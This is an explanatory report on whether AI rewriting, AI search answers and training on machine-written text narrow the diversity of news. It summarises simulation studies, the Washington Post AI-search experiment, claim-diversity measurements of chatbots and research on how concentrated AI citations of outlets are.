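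The effect may be too small to detect for now. In the Danish simulation, replacing a tenth of the actual news supply with single-source rewrites lowered similarity by only about 0.01. American newspapers had a similar share of AI text in 2025, though much of it was probably not rewritten from other outlets. So finding no increase in similarity would not rule out a loss of independent reporting.

### Same words or same events?

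These studies all measured how articles are written. None tested whether outlets are increasingly covering the same events, which can also make news more uniform.

Suppose two newspapers each publish five articles a day, each about a different event, and both cover two of the same events. People who read both papers learn about eight events. If each paper then replaces a report on its own town council with an AI rewrite of the same national story, the papers share three events and their readers learn about seven. The coverage of the two original shared events stays the same, so comparing its wording before and after would show no change.

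AI could also make news more varied. If it writes the weather report and the match summary, a reporter might have time to attend the council meeting. The heavy use of AI for weather is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with newspapers cutting staff and filling the space with whatever is cheapest to produce.

Researchers could test whether published news has become more uniform by counting how many different events a fixed group of outlets covers each week and how many of those events appear in only one outlet. They would need separate counts for subjects such as local government and courts, because a hundred extra weather reports could otherwise hide the loss of coverage of a few council meetings.

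## Does the narrowing grow when models reuse machine-written text?

The narrowing can grow when models reuse machine-written text, depending on how they reuse it and whether new material is added. A newsroom's model might rewrite an article that was already a rewrite, an AI search tool might base its answers on machine-written pages, or a developer might train a new model on an old model's text. Of these, only repeated rewriting has been tested on a country's news.

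### Rewriting the rewrites

Johansen and Baumann extended one of their Danish simulations to three rounds. In each round, DeepSeek replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the articles in the homogeneous environment with single-source rewrites. The rewrites stayed in the collection, so DeepSeek could rewrite its own earlier output in later rounds.

After three rounds, coverage was still more varied in embedding space than the human-written original, which had a mean within-topic similarity of 0.838. When DeepSeek replaced 10 per cent of articles per round, similarity fell each round and ended at 0.814. At 25 per cent, it ended at 0.806. At 50 per cent, it fell to 0.809 in the first round but rose to 0.821 by the third.

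Most of the recovery came from the growing share of AI-written articles, rather than from each rewrite of a rewrite being more typical than the last. Replacing half the articles three times leaves only an eighth of them human-written, so pairs of AI-written articles grew from 23 to 77 per cent of all pairs. These pairs are more alike than pairs of one AI-written and one human article. Within each type of pair, similarity changed little.

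The formula for mixing human and AI-written articles gives almost the same result as the simulation. With DeepSeek's average similarities from the first round (0.769 for human–human pairs, 0.721 for mixed pairs and 0.773 for AI–AI pairs), it predicts that similarity rises by about 0.016 as the AI share grows from 50 to 87.5 per cent, compared with 0.012 in the simulation. The formula also predicts almost no change between shares of 50 and 57 per cent. In the simulation, three rounds at 25 per cent brought the AI share to 57 per cent, and about 15 per cent of the articles were rewrites of rewrites. Similarity was within 0.003 of its level after a single round at 50 per cent.

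So repeated rewriting seems to have added little narrowing of its own, at least over three rounds. The evidence is thin, because Johansen and Baumann ran each version once, with one model and one prompt. They also note that their design cannot separate the effect of rewriting AI text from the effect of having more AI text.

The number of original reports behind the coverage falls much more than the similarities indicate. In the simulation, a report is lost if the program replaces it and no surviving article descends from it. For an event with twelve reports, replacing six articles per round would leave about five of the original reports after three rounds, either intact or through descendants. Replacing one per round would leave nine or ten. Yet in both cases, mean similarity could remain below its starting level.

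Each rewrite can also lose details. DeepSeek omitted about a quarter of the named entities when it rewrote agency copy. If it omitted the same share every time, about 42 per cent of the original names would remain after three successive rewrites. The true figure is probably higher, since names kept in one rewrite tend to be central to the story.

### A point, a cycle or a style?

Three rounds may be too few to show the long-term effect of repeated rewriting. Other researchers have run much longer chains, in which a model rewrites a text and passes on only the new version for the next rewrite.

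Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains for 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. They told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. To find out whether different starting texts ended up with similar values, they fitted a straight line:

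final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a stable value of I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, I is 6 and s is 0.4. A text that starts the chain at 15 years ends it at 12, one that starts at 5 ends at 8, and one that starts at 10 stays there. The attractor is therefore 10, with a strength of 0.6.

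Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but a slope of 0.9 would count as one even though it removes only a tenth of the difference between two texts in 50 steps. The attractors' strength is more informative. It was greatest when models continued a text and least when they rephrased it, the task closest to rewriting news. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, while positivity changed little when models only rephrased.

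These are attractors for style and tone. A polite 300-word report on a strike and one on a football match would score similarly on several of these measures, but their content would still differ.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts for 15 rounds and found that the wording of each version closely resembled that of the version two rounds earlier. For example, paraphrases of a sentence about the filibuster alternated between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection". With GPT-4o, the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart was about 19 per cent. Switching between models or prompts did not break the cycle.

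However, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. This encourages repetition, and the cycle weakened when they chose a candidate at random instead.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tested how much it matters how a model chooses each word, using opening sentences from BBC news articles, books and film scripts. When models always chose the most probable next token, the sentences soon stopped changing or entered a short cycle. When GPT-4o-mini drew tokens at random at a temperature of 0.7, a BBC sentence took an average of 163 different forms over 500 rounds. In 76 per cent of the runs that began with a news sentence, the model was still producing new sentences during the last 50 rounds.

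That count overstates the variety because a sentence counts as new even if only a comma has changed. Still, newsroom software that draws tokens at random would probably not repeat an exact cycle, especially with whole articles. When Geng and colleagues tested paragraphs, they rarely saw a whole one recur within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often did.

The paraphrasing experiments therefore show cycles in the wording of a single text, and the telephone game shows a drift towards a common style. Neither shows that reports on different events, or reports that give different facts about one event, eventually become the same text.

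### When a reused article contains an error

Reuse can also keep false claims in circulation. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models wrote short articles over five rounds from a mix of accurate and inaccurate accounts of 12 facts. From the third round, some writers received the previous round's articles as part of their material, while others received the same amount of outside material instead.

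By the last round, articles in the first group were 7.29 percentage points more likely to contain the complete false claim, but 8.33 points less likely to endorse it. A model might turn "the briefing was in Houston" into "some accounts place the briefing in Houston", which is more cautious but still gives the next writer the wrong city.

Liu then removed the false details from the reused articles. The models mostly kept reproducing the errors, probably because the outside material still contained them. Three quarters of the new accounts from outside were false, a much higher share than most newsrooms receive. The experiment measured errors, not diversity, but it shows that adding new material to a loop does not correct errors if the new material repeats them.

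### Searching a web full of machine-written pages

A model that searches the web can retrieve machine-written text even if nobody gives it any. Whether this narrows its sources depends partly on how the search engine ranks pages.

For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 more pages per question, each combining a random selection of the original ten. The researchers prompted it to write as a specialist in search engine optimisation and to include distinctive keywords from the originals. They added one AI-written page per question in each of 20 rounds, which raised the AI share of the pool from zero to two thirds.

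They ranked the pages with BM25, a standard word-matching method, and with a language model. The table shows the average number of machine-written pages in the top ten results.

| Machine-written pages in the pool | Top ten, BM25 | Top ten, language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 of 20 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 20 of 30 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

If the ranking had ignored who wrote a page, the numbers would have been about 3.3, 5.0 and 6.7, so both methods amplified the AI share. The answers that a model wrote from these results stayed between 68 and 71 per cent accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in sources.

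Yu and colleagues measured the share of machine-written pages, not how alike the pages were, although they describe the result as a collapse in diversity. Their setup does imply a loss of independent sources, because eight machine-written pages in the top ten add no reporting to the ten original pages they were based on. The keyword prompt probably helped these pages rank highly, so ordinary AI-written news might not rank as well. The model always wrote from original pages, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model reuses its own earlier pages.

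The marketing firm Graphite simulated what happens when AI search systems reuse their own answers, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*. It started with real web pages that such systems had found, then turned the models' answers into articles and used those as sources in later rounds. The models became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations, for example when asked for San Francisco's best restaurant. Graphite sells advice on how to appear in AI search results, so it has a commercial interest in attention to how these systems choose sources. The simulation also does not show how often real search tools retrieve pages derived from their own answers.

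For news, agreement between answers can be good or bad. Everyone should get the same election result, but not necessarily the same explanation of why a party lost.

### Training on machine-written text

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training models repeatedly on their own output can cause model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and the models' text eventually stops resembling the original data.

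*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times and then make a new die whose probabilities match the results, the new die can never land on a number that didn't come up. The chance that at least one number is missing after ten rolls is about 73 per cent. Each further round can remove another number, and missing numbers never return.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out the same process for words. If a word has frequency p, the chance that it is missing from a batch of M generated words is

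(1 − p)^M

A word that appears on average once per 100,000 words has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a batch of 100,000. This can happen even if the model doesn't favour common words. The rare word's frequency stays the same on average, but the word can vanish by chance, as a rare gene can in a small population. The loss is permanent if the new text replaces all the old text, but the word can survive if some of the old text is kept.

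Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated text to the human-written data instead of replacing it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) confirms this in experiments with small models, and also finds that fresh data stop the decline. Choosing the most probable outputs for the next round of training makes diversity fall faster, much as Wang and colleagues' selection of the most probable paraphrase favoured repetition.

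Riis also proves that the rule for choosing what to publish can change the outcome. If everything models generate enters the public record, its text eventually has no more structure than a model with a short memory could produce. Richer structure can survive if text is selected for quality, correctness or novelty. The proofs concern n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, and Riis does not claim that modern language models behave in exactly the same way. The type of selection also matters, since in an illustration based on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter that favoured text the model could easily continue made the output more repetitive.

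#### A measurement in embedding space

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, measured the training loop in a way that is easier to compare with the Danish study. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2023, and had it review the 2024 submissions. They then trained four successors on equal numbers of 2024 reviews, varying the share the model had written, and had each successor review the same 2,000 papers.

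They combined each model's reviews of the same paper into one point in embedding space, then used the variance of these points to measure the spread of the reviews. They also had each model review every paper three times and measured the average distance between those reviews.

| Machine-written share of new training reviews | Spread across papers | Distance between reviews of the same paper |
|---|---|---|
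| 0% | 0.609 | 0.159 |
| 33% | 0.584 | 0.153 |
| 66% | 0.580 | 0.147 |
| 100% | 0.579 | 0.142 |

The spread fell by about 5 per cent. More than four fifths of that fall occurred at the lowest share of machine-written reviews, so keeping two thirds of the new training data human-written did not prevent it. This does not contradict the findings of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because Ho and colleagues replaced official reviews with generated ones instead of adding to them, and a 5 per cent contraction is far from collapse.

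The models' judgements also narrowed. When the machine-written share was 33 per cent, the proportion of reviews scoring a paper 6 rose from 33.4 to 43.3 per cent, while the proportion scoring a paper 3 fell from 20.1 to 8.9 per cent. For an author, the drop in critical reviews could matter more than a small change in embedding space.

Ho and colleagues found that narrowing can build up when models train on machine-written reviews a second time, but that one round of training on official reviews removed any consistent sign of it. They compared models whose predecessors had trained on machine-written reviews with models whose predecessors had not. When both groups then trained only on machine-written reviews, the models with earlier exposure produced reviews of the same paper that were 7.9 per cent closer together. When both trained only on official reviews, the distances between reviews of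 the same paper were almost identical, and the spread across papers was slightly higher for the models with earlier exposure.

Two steps with one small model cannot show how large commercial models will develop. Peer reviews also follow a set form and assess a paper that every reviewer can read, whereas a journalist may have facts that no one else has. Some "official" reviews may have been written with AI, so the comparison may not be purely between people and machines.

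### Which loop do newsrooms face?

Rewriting articles is probably the most immediate way newsrooms feed machine-written text back into models. Journalists already monitor and copy competitors, and a model can do this faster. Based on the 2025 newspaper audit, if a newsroom picked American newspaper articles at random to rewrite, about one in eleven would be at least partly AI-generated. There seems to be little evidence on which articles newsrooms give their models, so the real rate could be quite different.

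Most news stories are also short-lived, which limits how many times the loop can repeat. An article about Tuesday's council vote might go through several rewrites by Wednesday, but coverage of Thursday's court case starts with new documents and witnesses. The Danish simulation runs all three rounds on the same events without adding any reports, so it is closer to what might happen to a health guide or a profile of a politician, which outlets can recycle for years.

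The retrieval and training loops can last longer because web pages and training collections accumulate. Newsrooms also have less control over these loops. An editor can forbid using a model to rewrite competitors' articles, but cannot decide how a search engine ranks pages or what a technology company uses for training. Those companies can keep human-written archives and add new reporting, but only if someone produces it.

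The simplest way for a newsroom to break the rewriting loop is to work from interviews, documents and original reports. If every rewrite starts from one of these, no article is more than one step from human reporting, however many outlets use AI. But newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI, so an editor often has to trace a story back to its first publisher to avoid rewriting a rewrite.

As long as news agencies' reporters gather the facts themselves, outlets that rewrite agency copy stay close to an original source. If an agency began distributing rewrites of other outlets' articles, every client would start one step further from the original source, and any missing detail or mistake could reach all of them at once.

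## Do readers end up seeing a narrower range of information?

The range of information readers see can widen while the range outlets publish narrows, or the reverse. Most people read only a tiny part of the day's news, so what they see depends largely on how they find it. For example, outlets might publish a hundred different reports while everyone reads the same three. If outlets later published only sixty but a search tool led people to different ones, the audience could see all sixty.

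Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a survey covering 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The Reuters Institute reports that 35 per cent of respondents use chatbots to compile stories from different outlets.

Each reader can also see a wider range of topics while the audience as a whole sees a narrower one. Suppose Maria reads about housing and migration, and Jonas reads about schools and hospitals. Each sees two topics, and together they see four. If both then read about housing, migration and schools, each sees three topics, but the total falls from four to three. They also now have three topics in common, where before they had none.

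### The Washington Post experiment

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 38-day test of AI answers in the *Washington Post*'s website search in October and November 2024. The newspaper assigned 26,639 readers to ordinary search results and 10,922 to a version with an AI answer above the results that cited up to five *Post* articles. Both groups searched the same archive, so any difference in what they saw came from the search page and not from what the newspaper had published.

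Lee and colleagues used a topic model, which is software that groups articles by subject, to estimate the share of each article that was about each of 58 topics. An article that was 60 per cent about politics and 40 per cent about economics added 0.6 to a reader's politics total and 0.4 to their economics total. Each AI answer counted as much as one opened article, and the researchers calculated its topic shares by averaging those of the articles it cited.

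From these totals they calculated the effective number of topics, which is 4 for someone who reads equally about four topics and lower for someone who reads mostly about one of them. They also identified the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers and counted how many people in each group saw an article or answer mainly about one of them.

| Measure | Without AI answers | With AI answers | With AI answers, counting only opened articles |
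|---|---|---|---|
| Effective topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Effective topics across the group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Group's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% | 38.2% |
| Readers who saw one of the 14 widely read topics | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |

With AI answers, consumption was less concentrated, both for individual readers and across the group. Readers also had more in common, because consumption of the 14 widely read topics rose by 69 per cent per person. Concentration still fell because consumption of the other 44 topics rose even more.

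The answers also reduced the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result from 53 to 32 per cent, while 14 per cent of searches led straight to a cited article. Follow-up searches rose from 10 to 22 per cent. People read fewer articles per search, but they searched so much more often that they read about 6 per cent more articles overall.

#### How much did readers gain?

Almost all of the gain for individual readers came from the answers, as the last column of the table shows. The articles each reader opened covered about as many topics as before, and slightly fewer people opened an article about a widely read topic. Across the whole group, though, even the opened articles were spread over more topics.

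The gain is this large only if an answer counts as much as an article. The answers averaged under 100 words and the articles about 1,200. If an answer counted as a tenth of an article, consumption of the widely read topics would rise by about 8 per cent instead of 69. A good summary gives more information per word than an article, so the fair figure is probably between the two. Measured in words, total consumption rose by 14 per cent.

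Averaging the topics of up to five cited articles may also make an answer look broader than it is, but this probably does not explain the result, because the gains were larger when Lee and colleagues estimated topics from the answers' own text. With a second version of the topic model, however, the gain per reader was only 0.32 effective topics, a third of the original figure. The figures per reader also cover only people who saw at least two articles or answers. That was 30 per cent of the group without AI answers and 61 per cent of the group with them, so the comparison may be between different kinds of reader.

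The evidence that readers had more in common is strongest for people who would otherwise have read nothing. Lee and colleagues compared the topics of every pair of readers in each group, and average cosine similarity was 0.026 without AI answers and 0.068 with them. However, a pair scored zero if either person had no measured consumption, which was much more common without AI answers. Without those pairs, the averages were roughly 0.070 and 0.086, a much smaller difference. When Lee and colleagues assigned each article a single topic, similarity among these active readers was lower with AI answers than without them.

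The newspaper did not disclose how it assigned readers to get AI answers, and the share who got them varied by day. Lee and colleagues therefore compared people who had first searched on the same day. Adjusting for readers' earlier behaviour changed the results little.

#### One newspaper's archive

An archive written almost entirely by one newspaper's journalists helps isolate the effect of AI answers, because the supply of articles stays the same. But a reader could go from three topics to six and still get every fact from the *Post*. The archive also cannot show what happens when articles are machine-written or when a search service chooses between publishers.

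The experiment also did not measure facts or viewpoints. Two people who both saw news about immigration may have learned different things, and an answer may have left out the most important disagreement in the articles it cited. Lee and colleagues say that topic overlap does not show that readers saw the same facts.

### The Copenhagen study

The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. It describes *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), which compared the claims language models make about a topic with the claims on web pages found through Google.

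The study tested 27 models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and from OpenAI, on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and the rest concerned people and events from 12 countries, such as the Berlin Wall. Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts per topic, once without outside sources and once with passages retrieved from the web. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other.

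Wright and colleagues then calculated Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. Here it is the effective number of different claims, calculated with the same formula that Lee and colleagues used for topics. If a model makes one claim 70 per cent of the time and three others 10 per cent of the time each, its diversity is about 2.6.

Larger samples usually contain more rare claims, which would give models with larger samples an unfair advantage. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how completely each sample covered what the model could produce, then reduced the samples to the same level of completeness. The web sample was less complete than the others, so its diversity is probably underestimated.

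The web pages, up to 40 per topic, had an average diversity of 3,110. GPT-5, the most varied model, reached 2,621, which is about 16 per cent lower. The university's announcement describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but 18.7 per cent is how much more diverse the web pages were than GPT-5.

Most models were much further behind. Their average diversity was about 940 from memory and 1,596 with retrieved web passages, an increase of 70 per cent that closed only 30 per cent of the gap. Retrieval helped more for countries with more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73).

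The effect of retrieval did not show up when Wright and colleagues measured the same responses by the average cosine similarity of their embeddings. Embeddings can score contradictory sentences as similar. In the paper's example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94.

Wright and colleagues counted claims without checking whether they were true, so an invented claim could raise a model's score. This may partly explain why small models scored higher than large ones, although Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves. The software also sometimes counted two wordings of one claim as different claims. If people vary their wording more than models do, this would exaggerate the web pages' advantage.

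The result may also be out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its output was more than five times as diverse as that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. The output of newer models may now be as diverse as the web pages, or the improvement may have stopped.

#### What is knowledge collapse?

The university's announcement warns of "knowledge collapse". *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses this term for a process in which people come to rely on AI for easy access to common knowledge and lose knowledge that is less common. Unlike model collapse, it is a loss in what people know, and it could happen even if the models never got worse.

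Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use an economic model to describe another route. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what their community knows. If AI gives them good enough advice, they make less effort and this shared knowledge stops growing. In an extreme case, according to the MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), useful general knowledge gradually disappears.

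Wright and colleagues measured what models wrote, not what anyone learned, so their data do not show either process. Diversity rose from one generation of models to the next, which is evidence against the assumption that models' answers must keep narrowing. But a collapse could still occur if people replaced varied sources with a less varied one faster than the models improved.

### Do the two results conflict?

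The two studies mostly measure different things. Lee and colleagues counted how many topics people saw, while Wright and colleagues counted how many different claims models made about each topic.

Suppose Maria reads an article with six facts about housing, and Jonas reads one with six facts about migration. If they both read AI answers instead, each might get the same three facts about housing and the same three about migration. Each would then see two topics instead of one, and they would have six facts in common instead of none, but together they would see only six facts instead of twelve. Whether their range of information has widened or narrowed therefore depends on whether it is measured by the topics each reader sees or by the number of different facts they see between them.

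The studies also used different baselines. *Post* readers without AI answers opened fewer than two articles on average, so even a short answer could broaden what they saw. Wright and colleagues compared models with up to 40 web pages, more than almost anyone reads on one topic. Their result is about what a large population could find if different people read different pages.

The *Post* also added AI answers to its search results instead of replacing them, and people kept opening articles. Elsewhere, people seem to do this much less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 people for a month and found that only 1 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's summary above the results, led to a click on a cited source. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of these visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits without a summary.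 Google may show summaries for questions that need fewer clicks anyway, but *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites a field experiment with 1,000 users that also found a substantial fall in clicks.

#### Which outlets do AI answers use?

An AI answer's choice of sources matters more when people read only the answer, and that choice is often narrow. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares news outlets' shares of AI citations with their shares of web traffic in 76 countries. It measures concentration by summing the squares of the outlets' shares. In the median country, citations were 1.23 (Grok) to 2.08 (Gemini) times as concentrated as traffic. Some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable because each AI answer cites only a few sources.

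In Britain, the think tank IPPR found that, on average, 34 per cent of an AI tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*.

Results from Latin America are more mixed. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with three search engines on questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries. For English questions about events in the same country, every model drew on a narrower set of outlets than the search engines did. For questions in the local language, Grok drew on a wider set, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity drew on a narrower one. When people searched from their own country in its main language, 41.3 per cent of the news they got from search engines was domestic. The share from the models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. These were small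 or older models, so current ones may behave differently.

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) seems to contradict these findings. It concludes that AI search broadens the set of sources, based partly on the finding that fewer than half of the links in Google's AI Overviews were among the top ten ordinary results. But many answers can link to pages outside the top ten and still rely on the same outlets. The study also covered subjects such as products, where the choice of sources may be wider than in news.

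### What is at stake in public debate?

One worry is that readers will stop seeing minority viewpoints, especially those of groups with little money or political influence, which have few ways to reach the public besides the news. If a view appears in 2 per cent of the articles on an issue, and an AI answer uses five articles chosen at random, the chance that none of them contains the view is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. Even if one does, the summary may leave the view out. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Perplexity's summaries under-covered sources with a negative tone by about 10 percentage points.

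An AI answer that draws on several articles can make each reader more likely to see a rare view, but make it less likely that the view reaches the public at all. If 2 per cent of articles contain the view, someone who reads one random article has a 2 per cent chance of seeing it, compared with almost 10 per cent for someone whose answer uses five. But if a thousand people each choose their own article, about twenty will probably see the view and can tell others about it. If all thousand get the same answer, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody sees it.

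Independent reports also let people check one against another. Suppose two reporters each have a 10 per cent chance of getting a figure wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Exactly one of them will be wrong in 18 per cent of cases, and careful readers will notice that the reports disagree. If the second article is a rewrite of the first, both will be wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

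When ten outlets reprint the same agency report, they don't provide ten independent checks of the facts. An AI answer that compares two independent reports could reveal a contradiction to someone who would have read only one. This works only if outlets keep paying for separate reporting and the answer includes the disagreement.

But people need some facts in common to have a useful argument. Voters who disagree about a budget should at least know what is in it. The *Post* experiment suggests that AI answers can bring widely read topics to people who would not have opened an article about them. This helps if many citizens otherwise see no news on those subjects. However, a shared source can also spread mistakes widely. If an answer gives the wrong budget figure, everyone who relies on it gets the same wrong figure, and fewer people have read anything that would correct it.

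Less duplication could be useful too. Outlets share so much agency copy that someone who visits three sites may read the same paragraphs three times. An AI answer that gives the information once saves the reader time, and a newsroom that stops rewriting agency copy could send a reporter to cover something else. Judging by their extra searches, *Post* readers used AI answers to explore further.

Whether the public gains depends on how publishers use the savings. If people click less, publishers earn less from advertising and subscriptions, and may cut reporting instead of redirecting it. Carragher argues that falling revenue would also favour large owners, who can spread their costs over more readers. No one seems to have measured whether newsrooms that save time with AI do more original reporting.

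These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The public can share the same basic facts without ten sites carrying the same paragraph, so readers lose little if nine of those copies disappear. They lose much more if only one reporter covers a story instead of ten who would have asked different questions, even if a search service gives everyone a clear and accurate summary of what that reporter found.

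### What can editors and search services choose?

Search services can choose how many sources to use in each answer. In the example above, raising the number from five to twenty would increase the chance of including the minority view from about 10 to 33 per cent. This assumes that the sources are independent, since twenty versions of one report would add almost nothing. The *Post* experiment did not vary the number of sources, so it cannot show how much adding sources would change what real readers see.

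There is better evidence that the choice of sources matters. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval added more claims when the search results were more varied, although a correlation across 13 groups of topics does not prove causation. Licensing agreements and decisions to block AI services can also change which journalism users see. IPPR, a think tank, says in *Revealed* (2026) that AI tools pay for and favour some outlets and leave out others that block them. ChatGPT's top three news sources were the *Guardian*, Reuters and the *Independent*, while the BBC ranked below GB News and Al Jazeera. Perplexity, by contrast, often cited the BBC.

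Searching in more languages can add outlets, but they may not be independent. In Carragher's data, questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English did. Carragher also found that consulting more than one AI system gave readers more variety, but the gain was limited because different systems ranked outlets more similarly than their shared bias toward popular sites would explain.

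Placing an AI answer and its citations above the *Post*'s results reduced clicks on those results by 21 percentage points. A service that wants people to read original reports could make the links more prominent or point out where the sources disagree. Lee and colleagues recommend experiments that change the answer and the position of its citations separately, because the *Post* introduced both at once.

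*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), based on interviews with journalists, uses the term "AI-mediated source horizon" for the range of sources that AI research tools bring to a journalist's attention. Counting the people quoted in an article does not show who never came up in the search. Before publication, editors can widen the range of sources by requiring reporters to look outside the tool and by giving the tool specific documents to work from.

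Outside researchers may soon be able to test more of these choices. In August 2026, the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act. Kerche and colleagues explain that OpenAI must now assess the risks in how ChatGPT selects sources, and that approved researchers can request data to study its effects on media pluralism.
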